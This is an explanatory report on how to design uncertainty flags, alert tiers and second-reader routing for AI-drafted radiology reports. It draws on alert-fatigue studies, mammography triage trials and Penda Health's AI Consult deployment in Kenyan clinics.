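Most medication alerts interrupt the doctor. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies of mostly interruptive alerts, and almost all of the studies found that the alerts improved prescribing. Interruptions can also do direct harm. One alert in the review made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, which delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately.

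Doctors seem reluctant to take advice from pop-ups. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviews 39 articles on alert design. In the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a change in the prescription, prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice delivered in other ways.

In four of the seven alternatives, the alert went to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors find a colleague's advice more polite and are used to consulting pharmacists about drugs. They also suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts. If filtering explains most of the gap, a radiology department would gain more from a better threshold than from a gentler display.

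*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* describes a less intrusive design that would suit a draft report. The alert appears under the prescription as the doctor types, coloured red, orange or blue by severity, and doesn't block anything. When the doctor changes the prescription as recommended, the alert disappears. A mark on a doubtful sentence could also disappear once the radiologist has corrected the sentence.

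But silent marks are easy to miss. The Seoul emergency department used alerts of this kind, and doctors overrode about half of the appropriate ones. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described missing alerts and reading them superficially. A pop-up gets noticed, but frequent pop-ups will make superficial reading worse.

Silent marks are therefore a sensible default, with interruptions at signing only for doubtful statements about potentially fatal findings that the radiologist hasn't yet dealt with. At the flag rate of about 7% in the earlier example, a radiologist reporting 100 X-rays a day would see about seven flags. If one in ten of those concerned such a finding, the radiologist would be interrupted less than once a day on average.

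Requiring the radiologist to click "checked" on every flag would add little. Hussain and colleagues cite a study of doctors who overrode an alert by saying they would monitor the patient. The records contained evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

### Tiers and roles

Tiering means giving more serious alerts a different appearance or making them harder to dismiss. The best-known evidence for it is Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction checking service. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without.

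The 100% acceptance rate in Paterno's study suggests that doctors had little choice, so blocking the order may have raised acceptance more than the tiers did. Hussain and colleagues excluded alerts that were almost impossible to override. In the remaining studies, tiering, shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding did not appear to raise acceptance.

Two tiers are still worth having for draft reports. The threshold for a missed pneumothorax may need to be much looser than the one for a misdescribed spine, and radiologists can't treat the resulting flags differently if they all look alike. More than two tiers would be hard to justify on this evidence.

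Role tailoring, or sending each alert to the person best placed to deal with it, was the only alternative in the review that appeared to raise acceptance. In radiology, a technician could often resolve some flags before the radiologist opens the draft, such as a possible comparison with the wrong earlier X-ray, or a draft that mentions the left wrist when the request was for the right. However, the evidence comes from pharmacists, who have an established role in advising doctors on drugs, so it may not apply to technicians.

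A general notice that AI makes mistakes takes none of radiologists' time, unlike these designs. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical context and found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. But a permanent banner over every draft will probably lose its effect as radiologists get used to it.

### Explaining the answer or explaining the doubt

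Written rationales can make errors more persuasive, as the experiments on radiologists and language models showed. In a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right in 10 of 12 cases. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

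| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation gained 4.8 more points than a bare prediction when the AI was right and lost 6.5 more when it was wrong. On these figures, the explanation is better if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. An ordinary draft should easily meet that threshold, but flagged text is more likely than usual to be wrong. If the flag has a PPV above 42%, an explanation supporting the flagged sentence would do more harm than good.

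Results from members of the public may not apply to radiologists, but Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. A bare prediction raised the doctors' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points and a written explanation by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but the doctors named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

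The doctors' confidence did match their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations than when they worked without AI. An explanation can therefore help a clinician judge when to be sure, even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

Explaining why the model is uncertain may be safer. Wang and colleagues built software that shows which parts of the input make a model uncertain. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and the software traced much of its uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist said the entry was too crude because a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked. The explanation therefore gave the doctor something to follow up, which a score of 0.916 alone would not have done.

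The five blood-cell experts also saw such explanations after giving their first answers. Their confidence tended to rise when the model was right and fall when it was wrong and uncertain. When the model was wrong but its uncertainty score was low, the results were mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong answer because the model marked as uncertain the same features they had doubts about. They seem to have taken this as support for their answer.

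Any explanation also takes attention away from the image. In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, adding a short reason to each piece of scheduling advice raised the share of viewing time spent on the advice from 19% to 24% and lowered the share spent on the schedule itself from 73% to 65%. Participants accepted about 4.5 out of six suggestions with or without the reasons. Less time on the image is a real drawback for a radiologist, so a reason should be a few words long, describe the doubt and point to a place on the image.

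### Before or after the radiologist's own reading

Software could hide the draft until the radiologist has studied the image, so that the draft can't anchor their first reading. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion, and they recommend letting the clinician answer first.

Their results support this only weakly. Among the primary care doctors, final accuracy differed by about two percentage points between the two orders, well within the margin of error. The main evidence is that when the AI went first, more doctors were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only where the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among doctors who saw written explanations.

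Each doctor saw only two or three cases that the AI got wrong. With an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a doctor who ignored the AI would still get all of them wrong about three-quarters of the time. The label is therefore weak evidence about any individual doctor, but random assignment makes the comparison between groups more informative.

Making an initial reading before seeing the advice also gave limited protection in the Milan mammography study, where radiologists abandoned a correct initial reading for altered advice about a third of the time.

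A hospital has to weigh this modest benefit against the time it takes. Drafting saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray at Northwestern. If radiologists had to record their own findings before seeing the draft, most or all of that saving would disappear. Looking at the image for ten seconds with the draft hidden would use up about a third of it, or less if the radiologist then checked the draft faster. Software can enforce the delay, but it can't make radiologists use it to search the image.

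For routine work, it is hard to justify on this evidence having clinicians write a full independent report before they see each draft. A brief look at the case first seems worth the time, particularly for catching findings that the draft may omit.

The hospital can choose when to show the flags. Radiologists who see them as soon as they open the draft may skim the unmarked sentences. If the flags appear only after a first pass, radiologists have to read every sentence without knowing which are marked, and then return to the marked ones. When only about 7% of drafts carry a flag, this second look adds little time overall.

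Early mammography software followed the same rule. Anchoring is also less of a problem with a flag than with a diagnosis, because a flag prompts the radiologist to look again without offering a rival answer. However, radiologists may learn to hurry through the first pass and wait for the flags. No study described here has tested delayed flags on draft reports, so it would take a trial to find out whether this happens.

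### A sample draft

The table illustrates how one defensible design might look for the 70-year-old man with a cough and a fever. All of its frequencies are invented. The radiologist has looked at the X-ray and read the draft once, and the marks have just appeared.

| Text of the draft | Mark beside it |
|---|---|
| There is a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia. | None |
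| There is a small pleural effusion on the left. | Amber: check for fluid at the left base. 4 in 10 such sentences needed correcting. Repeated drafts disagreed. |
| There is no pneumothorax. | None |
| The heart is normal in size. | None |
| There is mild wear in the spine. | None |
| *Line below the draft* | Amber: check the top of the left lung for a finding not mentioned. 1 in 10 such prompts led to an addition. |
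| *Notice above the draft* | AI draft. 2 in 100 unmarked sentences needed correcting. |

The software also assigns some uncertainty to the statement about the spine, but too little to pass the threshold for a minor finding. If the software had flagged the sentence about pneumothorax, the mark would have been red, and a prompt would have appeared at signing unless the radiologist had already dealt with the mark.

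Here the radiologist rechecks the base of the left lung, sees no fluid and deletes the sentence, which removes its mark. The radiologist then searches the top of the left lung again because of the line below the draft, finds the nodule and adds it to the report.

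## Sending uncertain cases to a second reader

Because a radiologist can always ignore a flag, a hospital could instead use the confidence score to change how a case is read. The software might withhold a doubtful draft, send the case to another radiologist, or put it on a list for later review. Large studies of this kind of routing in breast screening have had good results. Those results are harder to repeat with draft reports, partly because extra readings soon use up the time that drafting saves.

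### What each route needs from the score

If the software withholds a doubtful draft, the radiologist finds a blank template and dictates the report as before. The radiologist then can't accept wrong text from the draft or be distracted by it from a nodule it omits. Withholding a good draft by mistake loses only about 29 seconds, on Northwestern's figures, so even a mediocre uncertainty score may be good enough. The score should cover the whole report, though, because scores for individual sentences can't account for omissions. The main drawback is that a doubtful draft may still mention something the radiologist would otherwise miss.

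A second reading costs far more than flagging a draft for the first radiologist, and it needs a different score. That score should predict whether the report will still be wrong after the first radiologist has edited it, and whether another reader would do better. If the draft describes fluid that isn't there, the first radiologist can easily delete it, so a second reader adds little. A specialist is more useful for a faint nodule that is difficult for both the software and the first radiologist. To choose the right specialist, the software also has to identify which finding is in doubt.

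Later review is a second reading at a quieter time, like the morning checks on overnight scans at the children's hospital described earlier. Deciding which cases can wait requires considering urgency as well as the uncertainty score. An uncertain line about spinal wear can wait until morning, but an uncertain "no pneumothorax" has to be checked before then.

### Letting AI decide only when it is confident

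In August 2025, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues published the most detailed test of routing by uncertainty, in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they used 41,469 screening mammograms from 15,522 women in Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each one. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were interval cancers, which are found between a normal result and the next screening round.

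The AI model finds suspicious regions, classifies them, and gives the whole examination a probability of malignancy on a scale from 1 to 100. It also estimates how uncertain that prediction is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual, whatever the probability. If it is below, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* compares eight measures of uncertainty. Some came from Monte Carlo dropout, which involves running the model many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. Others came straight from the model's probability. The researchers calculated the measures either for the most suspicious region or for all regions.

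Three of the eight let the AI decide some cases without making screening worse. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and 0.08 when p is 1% or 99%. The simpler measures did at least as well as the more laborious ones, so the method should take less work to run.

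Verboom and colleagues set both thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when confident | AI decides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | Comparable |

The uncertainty measure made a large difference. When the researchers used only the highest malignancy scores to choose mammograms for double reading, radiologists had to read 91.1% of all mammograms to keep similar results.

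Almost all the saving comes from clearing normal mammograms. Of every 1,000 women, the AI would decide 381 cases alone, recalling four or five women and clearing the rest. Verboom suggests that women might prefer a radiologist to review the AI's recalls too. That would take very little time on these figures, but it would not help a woman whose cancer the AI had wrongly cleared.

The AI separated cancers from normal cases better when it was confident (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87). Its sensitivity on the confident cases was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The confident group in the test contained only about 77 cancers, so this gap could be due to chance, but the AI could also be several points worse.

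The rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) in a 52-year-old woman. The AI gave it a malignancy score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as confident. The first radiologist had also called the mammogram normal, and only the second reader caught the cancer. The AI alone would also have missed invasive cancers in two other women, but its uncertainty was 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule sent both mammograms to radiologists.

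In this retrospective simulation, the researchers applied the rule to old mammograms and looked up the radiologists' original decisions, so nobody worked through the shorter, altered list. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

The study also measured workload by the number of examinations read, not by reading time. Norwegian radiologists took an average of 41 seconds per screening mammogram (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). At that speed, double reading takes 22.8 hours per 1,000 women, and Verboom's rule would reduce it to 14.1 hours. If the uncertain mammograms took a quarter longer than average, that would rise to 17.6 hours, and the saving would fall from 38% to 23%.

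### Trials of AI triage in 2026

The best prospective evidence comes from sorting mammograms by risk of cancer rather than by uncertainty. An obvious tumour, for example, is high risk but leaves little doubt. Verboom's rule would let the AI recall a woman with such a tumour on its own, whereas the Swedish MASAI trial would have sent her mammogram to two radiologists.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which only the higher-risk mammograms went to a second radiologist. In the final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

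Interval cancers are a good check on this kind of routing, because a cancer that a less careful process wrongly clears will often be diagnosed before the next screening round. The result is reassuring, although the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Reading workload fell by 44%.

Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI does not show that AI can safely clear cases alone. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks. AJMC (2026) adds that the trial covered a single screening round and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

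Removing more human readings has a more visible downside. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Having the AI read first and sending only high-risk cases to a radiologist for a second reading could cut human readings by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A much larger trial of AI-assisted screening launched in England in November 2026 and should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

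### Does routing avoid alarm fatigue?

Withholding drafts avoids the problem of dismissed flags, because a radiologist can't dismiss a blank template. But a second reader can dismiss a referral, much as a doctor dismisses an alert.

The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) measured how often this happens by running commercial software alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women. Senior readers then reviewed 1,345 cases in which the software had recommended a recall and the radiologists had not, with the suspicious areas outlined. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers.

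Fewer than one referral in 100 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, and 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The readers seem to have coped well, although so many false alarms could cause alarm fatigue. Three of the 11 cancers were found in those quick reviews. The most common reason for dismissing a referral was that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram, which the software had not used. Finding about one extra cancer per 1,000 women was a real gain, but without three years of follow-up it is too early to say how many of the dismissed referrals were for real cancers.

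*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had that follow-up because it used old mammograms from two London centres. It replaced the second reader with AI and asked 22 readers to settle the cases that needed arbitration. The readers overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Thirteen of those women had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next round. The readers sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI, which had not correctly marked the cancer's position in 36 of the 84 cases where that position was on record.

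A hospital could make referrals harder to dismiss by mixing in some ordinary cases and not telling the second reader why each case was sent. This would make the second opinion more independent, but it would also require more readings.

Routing uncertain drafts to a second reader also means that errors in confident drafts are checked less. In the earlier threshold example, flag B left 25 of the 50 faulty drafts unmarked. If radiologists catch 40% of those errors, as the example assumed, 15 remain in signed reports. If the hospital released confident drafts unread, as Verboom's rule does with mammograms, all 25 would remain. Even if radiologists still had to sign every draft, they might read the confident ones faster once they knew that the doubtful ones had gone to a second reader.

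The cases that remain for human readers are also harder. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the mammograms the AI was unsure of. These mammograms were more often from women with dense breasts, but were about as likely to show cancer as the others (8.6 per 1,000, against 9.8 in the confident group). A radiologist reading only such cases would get fewer easy ones, and a simulation can't show how that would affect accuracy over a long session.

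Queues are the most predictable problem. In Warren's study, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, although total reading time fell by an estimated 40%. Warren and colleagues also report a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in Britain, so a hospital there may have few specialists available for second reads.

Waiting times rise much faster than referrals. Suppose a specialist can read ten referred cases an hour, and arrivals and reading times vary at random. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before reading is 14 minutes with seven referrals an hour and 54 minutes with nine. A small drift in the score can increase referrals. The GEMINI software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, about 12% more than the 13.0% in earlier data from the same site. When Google's screening system went live at 12 British sites, the researchers had to reset its threshold because the new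 cases differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

### The reading time for 1,000 X-rays

Northwestern's average reporting times allow a rough estimate for draft reports. At those averages, 1,000 X-rays take 52.6 hours to report without drafts and 44.4 hours with them. Suppose the hospital treats either the 73 drafts with flag B or the 325 with flag A as uncertain.

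Assume that a second reader doesn't see the draft and takes 189 seconds, Northwestern's average without a draft. Assume also that the two radiologists disagree on one referred case in five and settle each disagreement together in five minutes. Hovda and colleagues allow the same time for discussing a mammogram, although they measured an average of just over two minutes.

| Total reading time | 73 uncertain cases | 325 uncertain cases |
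|---|---|---|
| Draft and one reader for every case | 44.4 hours | 44.4 hours |
| Uncertain drafts withheld | 45.0 hours | 47.0 hours |
| Uncertain cases sent to a second reader | 50.7 hours | 72.3 hours |

Withholding drafts adds little work at either rate, but second readings add much more. If the hospital refers 73 cases, they use up most of the eight hours that drafting saved. If it refers 325, the department spends almost 20 hours more than if it had never used drafts. Drafting stops saving time at a referral rate of about 9.5%, or lower if uncertain cases take longer than average, as they probably do.

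The extra errors also take longer to find. Flag B's referrals take about six hours and include 25 faulty drafts, or 15 minutes per faulty draft. Switching to flag A's looser threshold adds 15 more faulty drafts, at nearly an hour and a half each, and the first radiologist would have corrected some of them anyway.

Follow-up tests can take more time than the reading. Hovda and colleagues estimate that replacing one of Norway's two screening readers with AI would save radiologists 3.3 working years annually. But if recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5% of women, the additional assessments would take 4.6 working years. Second readers of X-ray reports could similarly create work by recommending more scans.

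### Why free-text reports are different

In an interview (AJMC, 2025), Verboom doubts that her numbers apply directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Draft reports present the same problem. Dutch screening already uses two readers, so leaving confident cases to the AI saves two readings, and uncertain cases get only the two readings they would have had anyway. A draft report normally has one reader, so every referral to a second reader adds work. Removing the reader from confident cases would mean sending out reports that no radiologist had checked.

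Screening also involves only one decision, whether to recall the woman, while a report may cover dozens of findings. Suppose a report covers 20 findings and the software flags each as uncertain in 2% of cases. If the flags were independent, 33% of reports would contain at least one, far above the break-even rate. Flags on related findings tend to occur together, which would lower that figure, but a report still has many more possible reasons for referral than a mammogram.

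Screening researchers can also check their thresholds against biopsies and later cancers. Most sentences in a report can only be checked against another radiologist's opinion, and radiologists often disagree. Current scores for draft reports are weaker too. Verboom's model had an AUC of 0.87 for detecting cancer even on the cases it was unsure of, whereas ConRad's AUC for picking out acceptable reports was between 0.61 and 0.64. These figures measure different tasks, but nothing comparable to the Dutch result exists for draft reports.

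For now, withholding the least reliable drafts looks like the safest way to route cases. Second readings are easier to justify for a few dangerous findings, especially if the hospital refers a single question instead of the whole report. A chest radiologist could check the top of the left lung for a nodule in much less time than it takes to report the entire X-ray. However, a reader who looks only there will miss an unflagged mistake about another part of the image.

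## Traffic-light alerts in Kenyan clinics

A large field test of tiered AI alerts took place in Nairobi at Penda Health, a Kenyan network of 16 primary care clinics. The test used AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' notes during visits and responds with a green, yellow or red mark. At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as colleagues who could not. After managers began coaching staff and tracking unresolved alerts, the share of problems left unresolved by clinicians who saw the alerts roughly halved.

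The Kenyan results show how busy clinicians respond to alerts of differing severity over several weeks, and what managers can do when the response is poor. They do not show how good a confidence score has to be, because AI Consult's alerts mark suspected errors by the clinician, while uncertainty flags mark possible errors in the software's own text.

### From a button to three colours

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients without a doctor. In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, they had to click a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. But clinicians tended not to ask for advice when a case looked familiar, which is when an overconfident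 clinician most needs a check. A "check this draft" button in radiology would probably have the same weakness.

Clinicians often changed nothing after requesting advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024, and in 62% of them the clinician had made no changes in response to the advice. Clinicians followed 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. This gap is probably less alarming than it looks, because in most of the cases with major safety concerns the model had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician who then left the notes alone could be counted as following harmful advice.

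Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

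| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or leave |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician added anaemia to the diagnosis after a red alert pointed out that it was untreated. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a yellow alert that prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

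Penda's team set the boundaries between AI Consult's colours by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions, rather than using a numerical threshold, and then tested them with clinicians. Missing vital signs always had to trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered one at first, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking greatly to satisfy those alerts, so the team relaxed the rule. After launch, the team also corrected alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

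Testing also exposed problems that had little to do with the model's accuracy. The first design had only red pop-ups, so the team added the yellow bell for problems that did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. In one version, closing a red alert triggered a check of the next field while it was still half-written, which produced another red alert.

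The team first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. A prompt when a radiologist signs a report should be less awkward, because the radiologist has usually not yet told anyone the result.

### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The first month was an induction period. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it, or 39,579 in all. (The paper's headline total is 39,849. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reaches the same total by giving the first group as 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

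A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in induction month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Investigations | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, there was one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The plausible range for the reduction is 7% to 24% for diagnostic errors and 7% to 18% for treatment errors. The reductions in the first month were small enough to be due to chance.

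These are impressive results for a tool in daily use, but the panel judged only what clinicians had written. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

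The table uses the physicians' ratings to show the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last colour the model gave for that part of the visit. It includes visits where the software ran without showing the clinician anything.

| | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
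| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours tracked the physicians' judgments for everything except investigations, where the two were unrelated. A green tick means "no concerns", but physicians still found an error in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments that ended green. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the physicians agreed poorly on whether an error was present (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Even so, the figures are a reason not to put reassuring marks on a draft report.

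The red column comes closest to a PPV for these alerts, at 46% for diagnosis and 68% for treatment. The earlier estimate for sentence flags on good radiology drafts was about 3.4%. The alerts that Penda's managers asked staff to take seriously were therefore right more than ten times as often, so a hospital with much weaker flags should not expect coaching to work as well.

### Coaching and unresolved alerts

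Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response in any category was red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and the colour usually changes. The software also ran silently for the control group, so the researchers could see how often visits ended red when clinicians saw no alerts.

| | AI group, start | AI group, end | Control group |
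|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that started red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits that ended red | 35–40% | 20% | About 40% |

The similar starting rates suggest that red alerts initially had little effect, even though clinicians were supposed to acknowledge each one. Managers had reviewed the alerts and thought them generally good. From March they responded by having respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and present real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers', which surprised many clinicians. They offered weekly coaching and recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

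Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because those who wrote them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine saw the alert too late to act on it.

The left-in-red rate in the AI group then fell to 20%. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable after discovering during the induction month that they often arrived late. No group of clinicians had the repaired alerts without the coaching, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

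The improvement came partly from clinicians resolving more of the initial problems and partly from fewer visits starting red. The ratio of visits that ended red to visits that started red fell from about 83% to 57%. This is only a rough guide, because a visit can also turn red late, but it suggests that clinicians still left more than half of the initial problems unresolved after weeks of coaching. Fewer visits started red because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered alerts. Radiologists cannot produce this second gain with uncertainty flags, because the model drafts the text and will keep making the same mistakes until its developers change it.

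Clinicians also varied widely, which an average would have hidden. At the 10th percentile, among the most responsive clinicians, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again towards the end of the coached period, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had generally disengaged.

Staff liked the tool more than they followed its advice. They gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, although they rated only one in eight. Of the 57 clinicians, 36 answered a survey. All 36 said the tool improved their care, but some also complained of alert fatigue.

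A radiology department could copy most of this, including the silent control group, but it should be more careful than Penda about ranking people by unresolved flags. Physicians found no error in about half of the Penda diagnoses that ended red, so leaving the alert unresolved was often defensible. If the department's flags were less accurate than Penda's, a radiologist under pressure to clear them might start changing correct sentences.

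### The two deaths

Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about the AI group and five about the control group. Each group had one death.

The patient who died in the control group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software generated several red alerts to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but it was running silently, so the clinician never saw them.

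In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The software again generated several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. This happened early in the induction month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them.

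Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of the tool could have prevented both deaths. Neither death is clear evidence of alarm fatigue. The infant's case is a strong reason to record, from the first day of use, whether each alert reached the screen.

Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. But in three other reports from the AI group, it failed to suggest a safer alternative. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Coaching on alerts would not have prevented these failures, which are equivalent to errors in unflagged sentences.

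### The 2026 trial

A cluster-randomised trial designed around patients' health began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, so each officer's patients formed a cluster. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed data from 9,347.

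The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The crude failure rate was higher with the tool because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the controls. If failures were more common at such clinics whoever treated the patient, the crude rates would make the tool look worse than it was. Both the crude and the adjusted differences could be due to chance.

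Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost four cents.

### Why better notes did not change outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. In the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by about 13%. If every treatment failure came from such an error, and the tool prevented serious errors as often as trivial ones, failures would also fall by about 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering and power, detecting that change would take roughly 134,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000. The true effect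 could easily be smaller, since many patients with a cold recover whatever the clinician prescribes, and some patients get worse despite good care.

Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but it changes little in two weeks. Returning to a clinic is an imperfect sign of bad treatment. In the 2025 study, patients given medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because the first group got the medicines they wanted.

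The control group may have been unusually good as well. Some of its officers had probably used the new version in the earlier study, and may have kept the habits they learned.

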